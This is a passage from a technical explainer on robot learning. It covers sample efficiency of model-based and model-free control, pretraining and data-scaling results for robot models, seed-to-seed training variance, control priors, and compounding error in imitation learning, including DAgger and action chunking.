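The comparison even favours policy gradient, because Tu and Recht assumed it had exact values for the two better baselines, which a real learner would have to estimate from the same data. The fitted model does well because it uses all n measurements of every step, whereas policy gradient works from costs, each of which mixes the effects of many commands and disturbances.

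The analysis covers a special family of systems in which control effort is not penalized, and it holds only as N becomes very large. Tu and Recht chose this family because policy gradient provably finds the best controller for it. They note that this is not guaranteed in general.

*A Tour of Reinforcement Learning* (Recht, 2018) tests learning methods on small simulated systems. In the easier one, a force pushes an object along a line to a target. Ten observed steps were enough to fit a model to three digits of precision and derive a nearly perfect controller. Policy gradient, which uses no model, had only two numbers to adjust but needed thousands of times as many samples, and Recht could not get it to converge without a baseline and a more elaborate update rule. Another model-free method, least-squares policy iteration (LSPI), did as well as the fitted model with the same ten observations,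 so the lack of a model does not by itself explain why policy gradient learned slowly here.

Recht's harder test was an imaginary data centre with three heat sources. Without cooling, each source's temperature grows by about 1% a step, and a little heat spreads to its neighbours. Power is expensive, so the best controller cools as little as it can. If noise leads the learner to estimate a source's growth factor as 0.99 when it is really 1.01, the controller hardly cools that source, because the model predicts that it will cool on its own. The real temperature keeps climbing, and Recht's blog post on the same example, *Coarse-ID Control*, describes the outcome as a fire in the data centre.

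Dean and colleagues simulated the same system 100 times, with 60 rollouts of six steps each. Controllers that treated the fitted model as exact kept the temperatures stable in roughly 80 of the 100 cases and gave no warning of failure in the rest. When its error estimates are too large, the cautious method reports that it cannot find a controller. However, the naive controller often had a lower control cost when it worked.

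Model-free methods did not avoid the danger. In Recht's test, they were still far behind with ten times as many samples, and LSPI did worse than random search.

### Why large uncertainty makes models expensive

These results make model-based learning look better than it is in one respect, because the simulated systems were linear and the learner only had to find the numbers in the right kind of equation. Dean and colleagues also note that a learner can discover the dynamics of a linear system from any part of its state space. In a kitchen, measurements of a mug's motion on a dry table are little help in predicting how a wet plate or a bag of flour will move, so the robot has to collect data on each.

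The usual approach is to fit a model and then design a cautious controller around it. *Online Robust Control of Nonlinear Systems with Large Uncertainty* (Ho, Le and colleagues, 2021) points out that robust control can handle only small errors, so the model has to be accurate first. But estimating a complex system to a set accuracy quickly becomes impractical because it requires too many samples, too much computation or both. For nonlinear systems, estimation methods with guaranteed accuracy were mostly unavailable.

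Ho and colleagues propose doing without an accurate model. An engineer writes down the form of the equations and a range for each unknown number. At every step the algorithm picks values that agree with everything observed so far and applies a controller designed for those values. If the choice is wrong, the robot's motion sooner or later contradicts it or the controller does its job anyway. The number of steps at which the robot misses its requirements is at most

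M · (2cD/ρ + 1)

D is the width of the range, and ρ is the error the controller tolerates. M is the largest number of mistakes the controller makes when its values are within ρ of the truth, and c measures how much the algorithm moves between candidate values. Suppose an arm has to lift a load of unknown weight, with M = 2, c = 1 and a tolerance of half a kilogram. The limit is 82 mistakes if the load could weigh anything from 0 to 10 kg, but only 10 if it is known to weigh between 4 and 5 kg.

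The number of mistakes therefore grows in proportion to the initial uncertainty, which is a good result for a learner that starts with so little information. The size of the mistakes is more worrying, because Ho and colleagues' bound on how far the robot's state can stray grows exponentially with D. An arm lifting an unknown weight may swing a long way before the algorithm settles on the right value.

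### How pretraining moves the cost

A learner needs fewer trials if it starts with a narrower range of possibilities. Engineers can narrow the range with a control prior, a simple controller built from known physics. Companies that build large robot models narrow it with data from other tasks.

In April 2026 Generalist, a Californian start-up, announced a robot model called GEN-1. The company trained it on more than 500,000 hours of recordings from people who wore inexpensive devices while they worked with their hands. None of these recordings involved a robot. The model then learned each new task from about one hour of robot data. For comparison, Physical Intelligence used about eight hours of demonstrations for its sock-turning skill.

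Generalist published success rates on three tasks for GEN-1, GEN-0 (its model from November 2025) and a version of GEN-0 without pretraining.

| Task | GEN-0 without pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuums | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |
| Average | 19% | 64% | 99% |

Generalist produced these figures itself, on tasks it selected. The Robot Report's *Generalist introduces GEN-1 general-purpose model for physical AI* (2026) repeats them as claims and adds no independent test. Generalist says that some tasks it tried fall short of these rates, and that others would need a rate above 99% to be useful.

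The rise from 19% to 64% is the better evidence that pretraining helps, because it compares two versions of GEN-0. The rise from 64% to 99% has several possible causes, because GEN-1 used more data and computing power, new training methods (including learning from the robot's own experience and from human guidance), and new techniques for running the model.

Generalist also showed long runs without human intervention, including 1,800 packed blocks, more than 200 folded boxes and more than 100 packed phones. A robot with a 99% success rate would fold 200 boxes in a row only about 13% of the time, so either the true rate for boxes is higher than 99% or Generalist picked a lucky run. GEN-1 folds a box in 12.1 seconds, so even at a 99% success rate it would fail about once every 20 minutes.

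The pretraining recordings amount to 57 years of continuous activity, so the total amount of experience is still large. If GEN-1 learns 1,000 tasks, each task's share of the pretraining is 500 hours, much more than the eight hours for the sock. With 100,000 tasks, the share would be five hours. The approach is worthwhile if one model serves a great many tasks, or if an hour with a wearable device costs far less than an hour of steering a robot. Generalist argues that the wearable device does cost far less, since datasets of people steering robots are expensive and hard to enlarge.

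### Environments, objects and demonstrations

The kind of data matters as much as the quantity. *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) measured this with more than 40,000 demonstrations and 15,000 test rollouts on real robots. People recorded the demonstrations with hand-held grippers. The two main tasks, each with its own policy, were pouring water from a bottle into a mug and placing a computer mouse on its pad.

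In the first experiment, the researchers collected 120 demonstrations with each of 32 objects in a single room. They trained 21 policies for each task on different portions of this data and tested every policy on 8 new objects. Testers gave up to three points for each stage of the task, and the researchers converted these points to a score between 0 and 1. The score exceeded 0.8 on both tasks with 8 training objects, and it exceeded 0.9 with 32.

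New rooms were harder than new objects. When the researchers kept the object the same and varied the room, the score rose more slowly with each added room than it had with each added object. Extra demonstrations in the same room soon stopped helping, and policies trained on half the demonstrations did about as well as those trained on all of them.

The researchers concluded that a team should visit as many places as possible and record about 50 demonstrations in each, with a different object every time. With 32 places, this gave a success rate of about 90% in new rooms with new objects. They then tested the method on towel folding and unplugging a charger. Four people collected the data in one afternoon, and the policies again succeeded about 90% of the time in eight new environments.

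Reaching 90% took an afternoon of work, but the last 10% may take much longer. The study found that performance roughly follows a power law, so each doubling of the number of objects or rooms removes a similar fraction of the remaining shortfall. In round figures, going from 8 to 32 objects cut the shortfall from about 0.2 to about 0.1. If four times as many objects always halve the shortfall, reducing it to 0.01 would take about 3,200 objects, and reducing it to 0.001 would take about 320,000. The study tested far fewer objects than that, so the actual numbers could be higher or lower.

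Generalist also reports a scaling law for pretraining data. The company says that as GEN-0 and its data grew, the model improved on every task tracked, even without training on the task itself. The two findings don't confirm each other, because the 2024 study concerns the variety of data for one task and Generalist's claim concerns the total for all tasks. But both suggest that more of the right kind of data was still improving performance.

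### Whether more data will be enough

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, has argued that robotics faces a "100,000-year data gap". The figure is roughly how long one person would need to read the text used to train a large language model. Reading 240 words a minute without a break, a person would get through about 13 trillion words in that time. Robots have no comparable dataset because the web contains almost no records of the motor commands and forces that accompany an action. Goldberg proposes using conventional engineering to make robots useful now, so that they can collect data while they work. Amazon's item-picking model learned from data gathered in this way.

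Generalist's dataset does little to close the gap in hours, since 57 years is less than a thousandth of 100,000. Proponents of scaling can reply that hours are the wrong measure, because a robot that folds boxes does not need the equivalent of everything on the web, and VLAs already draw on web data. GEN-1's results also weaken the assumption that robots must collect the missing data, because people with wearable devices can record far more of it. If the company's figures hold up, 57 years of such recordings were enough to reach 99% on at least three tasks.

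However, the robot in these results received an hour of training specific to each task. Understanding AI points out that conventional automation has already taken over most of the tasks that individually justify a large effort. In the remaining work, the objects and surroundings keep changing, so the value of a large dataset depends on how well the robot performs without new training. Goldberg's approach has a related weakness, because robots at work collect data mainly where they already perform well enough to be worth running.

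The strongest evidence would come from tasks the developer did not choose. In September 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson published a list of 15 household challenges, such as opening doors and peeling an orange. Physical Intelligence demonstrated ten of them within three and a half months by collecting demonstrations for each. In January 2026 Holson published a harder list that includes making a bed, hammering a nail and catching an egg without breaking it. More than seven months later, no team was known to have announced a solution to any of these harder tasks, according to Understanding AI.

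## Why identical training runs give different controllers

Even with enough data, two training runs with the same algorithm and settings can produce controllers of very different quality. Cheng ran a popular RL algorithm, DDPG, six times on the pole and cart, changing only the random seed, the number that starts the random number generator. The seed determines the network's initial weights and the random variations in its actions that the algorithm uses to explore. The six runs progressed very differently, and one never improved.

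Training variance is the spread in performance between runs that differ only in their seed. Six runs are too few to measure it well, since one failure in six is consistent with a true failure rate anywhere from about 0.4% to 64%. *Control Regularization for Reduced Variance Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Verma and colleagues, 2019) also shows Recht's results from 100 runs of another method on a simulated walking humanoid. Many of these runs reached high rewards, but the spread was again huge.

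The random seed alone can cause such differences. *GzDRL* (2026) presents a robot simulator whose physics repeats exactly. Five training runs on a hovering task with the same seed produced the same learning curve, while five runs with different seeds produced widely different curves. On a real robot, friction, lighting and timing also vary, so even the same seed would not reproduce a run.

### How noise in the rollouts reaches the policy

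DDPG belongs to the policy gradient family, in which each update moves the weights along the gradient ∇J. Computing ∇J exactly would require an average over every possible rollout, so the basic algorithm estimates it from N of them:

∇J(θ) ≈ (1/N) Σᵢ Σₜ ∇log π_θ(aᵢₜ | sᵢₜ) · Rᵢ

Rᵢ is the total reward of rollout i, and ∇log π_θ is the change to the weights that makes an action more probable. The formula therefore strengthens actions from high-reward rollouts more than those from low-reward ones. According to Cheng, Ronald Williams showed in 1992 that the estimate is correct on average. A single estimate can still be far off, because the formula also strengthens the bad actions in a lucky rollout.

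The error in the gradient then passes into the policy. For a small step size α, Cheng gives the variance of the updated policy as

Var[πₖ₊₁] ≈ α² · (dπ/dθ) · Var[∇J] · (dπ/dθ)ᵀ

where dπ/dθ measures how strongly the policy responds to its weights. If the standard deviation of the gradient estimate doubles, so does that of the new policy.

The new policy then collects the next batch of rollouts, so in RL an early accident changes the data used later in training. If one run happens to shift towards pushing the cart left, the pole may fall early in most of its next rollouts, and that run will collect few examples of a pole near the top, while a run with a luckier first update will collect many. In image recognition, every training run uses the same pictures, whatever the network has learned so far.

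### A task with nothing to learn

A one-step task shows how large the noise can be. Suppose a robot pushes a carton once and receives a reward of 10 however hard it pushes. The policy draws the force a from a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ = 0.1, and the algorithm adjusts μ. The true gradient is zero because the expected reward is the same for every μ.

For a Gaussian policy, ∇log π is (a − μ)/σ², so the estimate from one push is 10 · (a − μ)/σ². Since a − μ has a standard deviation of 0.1, dividing by σ² = 0.01 and multiplying by the reward of 10 gives the estimate a standard deviation of 100. The average of N pushes has a standard error of 100/√N, so the algorithm needs 10,000 pushes to reduce it to 1.

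With only 100 pushes per update, the standard error is 10. At a step size of 0.01, each update moves μ by about 0.1 in a random direction. After ten updates, μ has typically drifted by about 0.3, three times the width of the policy. Two runs with different seeds would therefore push with different forces, even though neither has learned anything.

The usual remedy is to subtract a baseline from the reward before multiplying. With a baseline of 10, every sample becomes (10 − 10) · (a − μ)/σ² = 0 and the noise disappears. A fixed baseline leaves the expected gradient unchanged because (a − μ)/σ² averages zero, and so does any fixed multiple of it.

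### What baselines and critics leave behind

A baseline removes the part of the reward that the algorithm can predict before the robot acts. Suppose the carton's reward also varies with a standard deviation of 1 because the floor is sometimes slippery. With the baseline at 10, each push still gives an estimate with a standard deviation of 1/0.1 = 10, and the algorithm needs 100 pushes for a standard error of 1. If σ shrinks to 0.01 as the policy settles on a force, the algorithm needs 10,000 pushes again.

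Longer tasks have more of this noise, because the return after an action also depends on all the later actions and disturbances. Many algorithms therefore train a second network, called a critic, to estimate the expected return from each state and action. Using this estimate instead of the rollout's actual return averages out much of the noise from later actions and disturbances.

However, the critic has to learn from the same limited rollouts. While its estimates are wrong, it reduces the gradient's variance but also biases it. The policy also changes while the critic is learning to evaluate it, and Cheng warns that badly chosen step sizes can make both unstable. DDPG, the algorithm in his six runs, already computes its policy updates from a critic. Even with a baseline or a critic, each run still starts from different weights and gathers its own data.

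### Mixing in a known controller

Cheng and his co-authors proposed to limit how far the learned policy can take the robot from a physics-based control prior. Their method, CORE-RL, short for control regularized reinforcement learning, sends the robot a weighted average of the two actions:

u = u_RL/(1 + λ) + λ · u_prior/(1 + λ)

Here u_RL is the learned controller's action, u_prior is the prior's, and λ is the weight on the prior. With λ = 0 the robot follows the learned controller alone. The robot collects all its training data using the mixed action, and any policy gradient algorithm can train the learned controller.

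Suppose that in some state the prior pushes the cart with a force of 5, and that λ is 4. If the learned controllers from two training runs push with forces of 10 and 0, the cart receives 10/5 + 4 · 5/5 = 6 in the first case and 0/5 + 4 · 5/5 = 4 in the second. Mixing reduces the difference between the runs from 10 to 2. In general, it divides the standard deviation between runs by 1 + λ and the variance by (1 + λ)², which is 4 at λ = 1 and 25 at λ = 4.

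This result holds for a single update, with the same gradient noise and step size in both cases. Dividing the step size by 1 + λ would lower the variance of that update by the same factor, as the α² in Cheng's formula implies. Unlike a smaller step size, mixing also makes the robot behave sensibly from the first rollout and keeps all the runs collecting data from a similar region.

Mixing in the prior biases the controller's actions towards it. If the best force is 10 and the learned controller cannot output more than 10, the cart in the example never receives more than 6. Four fifths of the gap between the prior and the best action remains, compared with half at λ = 1. Cheng's theorem gives the same fraction, λ/(1 + λ), as an upper limit on the bias after training. Its proof averages the probabilities of actions, whereas the algorithm averages the actions themselves, so the limit is better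 treated as a guide than as a guarantee. If the motor can produce more force than the best action needs, the learned controller can also output more extreme actions to compensate for the prior.

### Choosing the weight and keeping the system stable

The prior should matter most where the learned controller is least trustworthy. CORE-RL can therefore set λ anew at every step from the critic's latest surprise, the temporal-difference error:

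δ = r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Q(s, a) is the return the critic expected before the step, and r + γQ(s′, a′) is the reward received plus the return it expects afterwards. The weight is λ = λ_max(1 − e^(−C|δ|)), where the designer chooses λ_max and C. With λ_max = 4 and C = 1, an error of 0 gives λ = 0, an error of 1 gives about 2.5 and an error of 3 gives about 3.8. The robot uses the error from the previous step because it cannot calculate the current error until it has acted. A small error on one step does not prove that the critic's long-range estimates are right, so the error is only a rough guide to confidence.

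Cheng also proves a stability result for priors designed by H∞ control, a method for building controllers that withstand disturbances. He treats the learned controller's deviations from the prior as one more disturbance. If these deviations and the errors in the physical model are bounded, the robot's state moves into a region around the target and stays there throughout training. The region's radius is proportional to

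model error + (learned deviation)/(1 + λ)

with constants that depend on the prior. If the two terms are equal at λ = 0, raising λ to 4 shrinks the radius to 60% of its former size. The robot must start where the prior can stabilise it, and a larger λ leaves it less room to find better behaviour.

### Results on a pole, a line of cars and a racing game

Cheng tested the method on three control problems, running each setting six times on the first two and five times on the third. For the pole and cart, he built the prior from a linear model with errors of about 60% in the masses and lengths. The mixed controllers learned faster, earned more reward and varied less between runs than the same algorithms without a prior. A weight of about 4 worked best. Higher weights reduced the variance further but also reduced the reward.

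Two simpler ways of using the prior did worse on this task. In one, Cheng penalized departures from the prior in the training objective, and in the other he trained the network to copy the prior before RL began. Both still produced high variance. On this task, the robot therefore needed the prior in its actions throughout training, not just as a starting point.

The car-following test used recordings of five cars driving in a line on an eight-mile stretch of public road. The learner controlled the acceleration of the fourth car and had to save fuel without getting too close to its neighbours. Its prior was a crude rule that switched between fixed acceleration and braking. Intermediate weights, around 5, again gave the best results. But the other cars followed recorded paths, so they could not react to the learned car.

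In TORCS, a racing simulator, the learner controlled steering, acceleration and braking, and was judged by lap time. It drove fastest with the adaptive weight, beating both the prior and DDPG alone, and its performance varied much less than DDPG's. Cheng left out his two other algorithms, PPO and TRPO, because without a prior they never completed a lap during training.

These experiments support the claim that a prior makes training more repeatable on problems where engineers can already write a passable controller. None of them involved training a policy on a physical robot.

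One objection is that many useful tasks have no such controller and a poor one limits the policy. Cheng acknowledges that needing a prior is the method's main limitation, but thinks it is reasonable to assume that one is available for most robots. For example, an engineer may be unable to program a precise insertion but can easily program the arm to move close to the hole. He adds that a designer could train a prior by imitation on a small amount of expert data.

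His answer is convincing for the approach to the hole, and the pole experiment shows that even a badly calibrated prior can help. It is less convincing for the insertion itself, where the prior provides no useful guidance and giving it a high weight would hinder the task. A prior learned by imitation would also lack the H∞ stability result, and would itself vary between training runs.

### How seeds distorted published comparisons

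Training variance also misled researchers about which algorithms were better. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (Henderson et al., 2017) found that seeds, settings and even the choice of code library could make published results hard to reproduce. Henderson's team ran one algorithm ten times and averaged the runs in two groups of five. The two learning curves looked like those of different algorithms, a finding that *How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) singles out. All the deep RL papers Henderson's team had reviewed, including their own, used five seeds or fewer.

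Suppose two of ten identical training runs fail and score 0, while the other eight score 100. If a researcher divides the runs at random into two groups of five, both failures land in the same group 44% of the time. That group then averages 60 and the other 100, a difference that would usually count as a large improvement if the groups came from different algorithms.

Researchers can also mislead themselves by trying several seeds and reporting a favourable one. *Let's Play Again* (2019) warns that this is a form of multiple comparison, in which the best score is partly due to luck.

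*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal et al., 2021) proposed better statistics, including the interquartile mean and the performance profile. The interquartile mean averages the middle half of the results and is reported with a confidence interval. The performance profile is a curve showing what share of runs exceeds each score. The interquartile mean suits a comparison of algorithms because a few extreme runs can't determine the result. Someone who can train only one controller also needs to know about the worst quarter of runs, which the interquartile mean leaves out.

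### The spread across 100 runs

Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured the full spread of performance across repeated training runs. They ran two standard algorithms, PPO and SAC, 100 times on each of 59 simulated control tasks. In one task, swinging up a pendulum, 30% of the PPO runs failed.

Common ways of reporting results hide such failures. Suppose that 70 of 100 runs score 800 out of 1,000 and the other 30 score 0. The average is 560, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 490 to 630, a range in which no run scored. The standard deviation is 367, so a band of one standard deviation around the average spans 193 to 927 and excludes the failed runs. The confidence interval measures uncertainty about the average, so it narrows as researchers add runs, even though the failure rate stays the same.

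Tanaka and Mahmood therefore report the spread between the 5th and 95th percentiles as a share of the possible score. They also compare PPO and SAC with TD-MPC and TD-MPC2, which plan with a learned model of the dynamics. The table gives average results for the last 100,000 training steps as percentages of the maximum score. The scores cover 48 tasks, and the spread covers the 21 on which every algorithm's good runs made reasonable progress.

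| Algorithm | Median run | 5th-percentile run | Spread from 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 30 | 21 | 33 |
| SAC | 32 | 26 | 25 |
| TD-MPC | 49 | 42 | 11 |
| TD-MPC2 | 50 | 39 | 17 |

The two model-based algorithms scored higher and varied less, with at most half as many training steps as SAC. The algorithms also differ in other ways, so the comparison does not prove that the model is the reason. Even TD-MPC's spread was twice the largest that Tanaka and Mahmood found in image recognition (5%). Rescaling the network's internal signals, a small change, narrowed the spread for PPO but mostly not for SAC.

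### Retraining vision-language-action models

Most VLAs learn by imitation from a fixed set of demonstrations, so chance events early in training can't change the data. The random seed should therefore matter less, and recent simulation results fit that expectation. *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (2026) reports standard deviations of about 0.4 percentage points across three training runs for each of two policies on a simulated manipulation benchmark. In *When to Switch* (2026), the average success rate over three runs was 33.3%, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, though results on individual groups of tasks varied more.

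Even a small spread between runs matters when the difference between two methods is smaller. *What Makes an Efficient VLA?* (2026) compares two designs over five seeds each. The better design won with every seed, averaging 79.0% against 77.9%. But its runs ranged from 77.2% to 80.0%, and the other design's best run reached 79.0%, so a researcher who compared the better design's worst run with the other's best would have reversed the ranking.

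The estimated benefit of a new training method can also depend on the seed. *FiberTune* (2026) tests a fine-tuning method on sequences of up to five household subtasks. With one seed, the ordinary method completed 3.68 subtasks on average and the new one 4.04, an improvement of 0.36. With another seed, the averages were 3.98 and 4.11, an improvement of 0.13.

The side effects of fine-tuning also vary between seeds. In *VLA-Retain* (2026), training one VLA to cope with new camera views raised its success on them by 70 to 74 points across three seeds, but lowered its success under other kinds of variation by 4.0 to 7.1 points. Gains and losses did not move together during training, so the result also depended on the choice of checkpoint.

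A small median difference between training runs can hide an occasional large one. *WorldToken* (2026) compares two seeds for each of 25 imitation-learning set-ups. The difference in success rate, relative to the average, was 1.7% at the median and 25% at most. Testing also adds noise, because many VLAs generate their actions from random numbers. In *Understanding the Impact of Geometric Foundation Models on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), repeated tests of one trained network on the same scenes differed by 2 to 3%.

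Even when results agree across seeds, another laboratory may get a different result if it follows a different training recipe. *RoboSeed* (2026) retrained a published robot model and reached a success rate of 57.8%, compared with 89.7% for the developer's weights. The retraining used less than a tenth as many training samples, so the gap reflects the difference in recipe more than the seed.

### Seeds on a real robot arm

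Differences between runs can be much larger on real robots than in these simulations. Cowling (2026), in *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, trained four imitation-learning policies to make a low-cost arm put a green ball in a basket and ignore two red ones. He trained four copies of one policy, the small vision-language-action model SmolVLA, on the same 200 demonstrations with different seeds and gave each copy ten trials.

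| SmolVLA copy | Trials in which the arm started | Successes | Success rate once started |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 of 10 | 1 | 50% |
| B | 3 of 10 | 3 | 100% |
| C | 6 of 10 | 4 | 67% |
| D | 10 of 10 | 7 | 70% |

The copies differed mainly in whether the arm moved at all. Once it did, their success rates were too similar to tell apart with so few trials. Cowling traces the freezing to the demonstrations, in which the operator stayed still for a median of 2.8 seconds before moving. SmolVLA predicts 50 actions at a time, which cover less than two seconds, so it was trained to predict no movement from the first images. He thinks the seed affects how strongly each copy learns to stay still.

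A test with another policy supports the explanation. Diffusion Policy, which generates actions by gradually removing noise, failed to start in 106 of 110 trials, but in only 15 of 150 after Cowling cut the idle seconds from its training data. The explanation is incomplete, because π₀.₅, a larger VLA that also predicts 50 actions, was trained on the same uncut recordings and never froze.

Copies of Diffusion Policy trained with different seeds still performed differently after the cut. With 100 demonstrations, one copy succeeded in 6 of 10 trials and the other in 0 of 20. With 200, the second copy did better at first, with 7 successes to 3, but succeeded only twice when Cowling retested it six days later. Twelve repeat tests of unchanged policies differed by 2 successes in 10 on average, so part of any gap between seeds is test noise. Cowling found no clear seed effect for π₀.₅ or for ACT,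 a smaller network trained from scratch, but his tests could have detected only a large effect.

The choice of weights to fine-tune mattered more than the seed. π₀.₅ succeeded in 4 of 110 trials when Cowling trained only 0.07% of its weights, and in 130 of 200 when he trained the whole part of the network that produces actions.

The standard way to look for the good copy without running each one on the robot is to measure how closely each policy's actions match demonstrations kept out of training. Cowling's follow-up study, *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (2026), found that this error differed by only about 1% between SmolVLA seeds trained on the same data, although the copies in the table succeeded between one and seven times. The check can't detect an arm that never starts, because the demonstrator always moved.

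The developer therefore has to test several copies on the robot and keep the best, which brings back the problem of choosing among seeds. If four copies all have a true success rate of 50% and each gets ten trials, the highest score will average 6.6 out of 10. The developer would need new trials of the chosen copy to find out that it is no better than the others.

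## How small errors grow during a task

Cowling's validation check tested each policy only in situations the demonstrator had reached, but a robot running its own policy soon reaches others. Suppose the gripper closes a centimetre too far along the handle of a mug. The mug tilts, the next camera image looks unlike any in the demonstrations, and the policy's next action is likely to be worse than the first. Roboticists call this compounding error. According to Physical Intelligence's *π∗0.6* (2025), which announced a robot model trained to overcome the problem, compounding error is why developers can fairly easily get a VLA to succeed at a task some of the time but struggle to make it succeed every time.

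### Long chains of steps

Long tasks are hard even when errors don't compound. If a task has 100 steps and each succeeds 99% of the time, independently of the others, the robot completes the task in 37% of rollouts (0.99¹⁰⁰). To complete it in 90% of rollouts, the robot would need a success rate of about 99.9% per step.

Retries greatly improve these figures. If the robot notices every failed step and can retry it once with the same chance of success, a step fails for good one time in 10,000, and the whole task succeeds 99% of the time. If half of the failures can't be retried, because the cup has broken or the screw has rolled under the table, the task succeeds 60% of the time.

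Compounding errors make a task more likely to fail than independent errors would. A slip at step 20 makes failure more likely at step 21, and it can leave the robot in a position from which none of the demonstrations show a retry.

### A cost that grows with the square of the task length

Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell put a limit on this effect in 2010. Suppose a task has T steps, each step costs between 0 and 1, and the policy picks a different action from the expert with probability ε. This probability is an average over the states that the expert visits. If J is the expected total cost, so that lower is better, then

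J(policy) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε

At each of the T steps, the policy has a chance of roughly ε of making its first mistake. After that, it may be in states that are not in the training data, so the proof uses the worst case, a penalty of 1 for each remaining step. At most T steps remain, so the expected total penalty is at most about T · ε · T, or εT².

With ε = 0.1% and T = 100, a policy whose mistakes had no after-effects would make 0.1 mistakes per rollout on average. The bound on the extra cost is 10, and doubling the length of the task quadruples it.

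Some problems are this bad. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite a problem in which a program learns to predict the next item in a sequence from the correct previous item, but when used must rely on its own previous prediction. For the same ε and T, their formula gives 4.7 expected mistakes instead of 0.1.

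### DAgger

More demonstrations of the same kind do little to solve the problem, because a good demonstrator rarely gets into trouble. Ross and his co-authors proposed an algorithm called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, that collects data where the learner goes:

1. Train a policy on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Run this policy and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the expert which action would be right in each of those states.
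4. Add the answers to the data and train a new policy on everything collected so far.
5. Repeat, and keep the policy that does best in validation.

Under certain assumptions, the extra cost is now at most about uTε, which grows linearly with the task length T. Here ε is the error on the states that the learner itself reaches, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. If an expert can undo any mistake at a cost of 5, the bound in the example above falls from 10 to 5 × 100 × 0.001 = 0.5.

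However, u can be as large as T. If the robot breaks a wine glass at the first of 100 steps, the remaining 99 fail even if the expert takes over, and the bound is again quadratic in T. The result also assumes that a single policy can closely match the expert on all the collected states, and it requires a number of training rounds roughly proportional to uT.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a kart-racing game whose track floats in space, so a badly steered kart falls off. A person supplied the correct steering for each image. A policy trained only on the person's own laps did not improve with more laps, because the laps were very similar and contained no recoveries from mistakes. DAgger collected one lap per round. After five rounds the kart almost never fell, and after 15 it never did. With an older method that mixed several policies, the kart still fell about twice per lap after 20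 rounds.

In a second game, Super Mario Bros., the expert always jumped over obstacles from a distance. The policy trained on its demonstrations often got stuck against an obstacle, because the expert had never been in that position. With DAgger, the policy also got stuck in early rounds, but the expert then supplied the right actions for those positions, and the policy learned to free itself.

Both experiments used games with simple controls. With a robot arm, a person can't easily tell from a recorded image which joint movements would have been right, so robot developers often use a variant in which a person watches the robot, takes over when it goes wrong and steers it back.

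### When actions are continuous

The quadratic bound treats an action as either the same as the expert's or different. That works for the buttons of a game, but it counts a robot as wrong if it turns a joint by 10.01 degrees instead of 10. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows that a learner's average error can shrink steadily with more data while its chance of matching the expert exactly stays at zero. In that case ε is 1, and the bound exceeds the highest possible cost.

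For continuous actions, the size of the error matters, and so does what happens to it from one step to the next. A simple model is

e(t+1) = a · e(t) + ε

where e(t) is the robot's distance from the intended path, ε is now the new error at each step, and a is the factor by which the old error grows or shrinks. Starting from zero, the error after 50 steps is about 1,164ε if a is 1.1. If a is 0.9, it never exceeds 10ε. With a new error of 0.1 mm per step, the robot is almost 12 cm off in the first case and less than 1 mm off in the second.

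The factor a depends on the physics and the policy's reactions. For a peg sliding into a funnel, a is below 1 because the walls push the peg back to the middle. For a pole balanced on a cart, a is above 1 without control, and a good controller brings it below 1.

Simchowitz and colleagues prove that imitation is not always safe, even when disturbances die out by themselves. They construct a family of control problems in which errors fade quickly, both without any control and under the expert's control. The expert is smooth, so its actions change only gradually from one state to the next. Yet for every learning algorithm that returns a similarly simple policy, there is at least one problem in the family where the policy's error in use is of the order of 1.05ᴴ times the error achievable on the expert's data, up to a ceiling, where H is the number of steps. After 100 steps, the factor is about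 130.

A simplified version of the argument uses one number, x, for the robot's deviation from its path. At every step the physics multiplies x by either 1.1 or −1.1, and the learner has no information about which. The policy can react by adding kx, so each step multiplies the deviation by 1.1 + k or −1.1 + k. Choosing k = −1.1 removes the deviation in the first case but multiplies it by −2.2 in the second. For any k, the factor has a magnitude of at least 1.1 in at least one of the two cases. The demonstrations don't help, because a perfect expert keeps x at zero and so never shows how to correct a deviation.

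In the full proof, the deviations would fade if the policy did nothing, but such a policy would fail to copy the expert. The reactions needed to copy the expert correctly on the demonstrated states make one of two indistinguishable systems unstable.

The result assumes that the learner doesn't know the physics and can't collect more data after the demonstrations. It also assumes that the policy reacts smoothly to the current state, has no memory, and adds at most a fixed kind of random noise. Policies that break one of these last three conditions can avoid the exponential growth in this construction. However, if the system is unstable when left alone, Simchowitz and his co-authors show that the growth can be unavoidable for any policy trained only on demonstrations.

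Better data can also prevent exponential error growth. If the demonstrations cover a wide enough spread of states around the ideal path, for instance because the expert's commands included random disturbances, ordinary behavioural cloning of a smooth expert multiplies the error by at most an amount proportional to the length of the task. This requires an expert who reliably corrects deviations. The exponential result is also a worst case, which proves that some problems behave this way but doesn't show that ordinary robot tasks do.

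### Action chunking

Many recent policies predict a chunk of actions and carry out several of them before using a new camera image. Developers usually justify the more complex of these policies by noting that people demonstrate the same task in different ways. Simchowitz and his co-authors found another benefit in a simulation of their difficult system. With plain behavioural cloning, the error on held-out demonstrations fell during training while the error in rollouts rose, and the policy did worse than random commands. Diffusion Policy did better than plain cloning when it chose one action at a time, and better still with chunks of four or eight, where the error no longer grew exponentially.

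They attribute this to the system's own stability. While the robot carries out a chunk, the policy can't react wrongly to a small deviation, so the deviation has time to fade. The explanation fits the theory, but the evidence comes from one artificial system designed to make simple policies fail. A robot balancing a pole might do worse with long chunks, because its errors grow whenever the controller isn't reacting.

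In practice, developers compromise. *KinetIQ Ascend*, a 2026 account of robot training by the humanoid robot maker Humanoid, describes policies that predict two seconds of movement but normally carry out only the first 200 milliseconds before predicting again.

### How RECAP learns from practice

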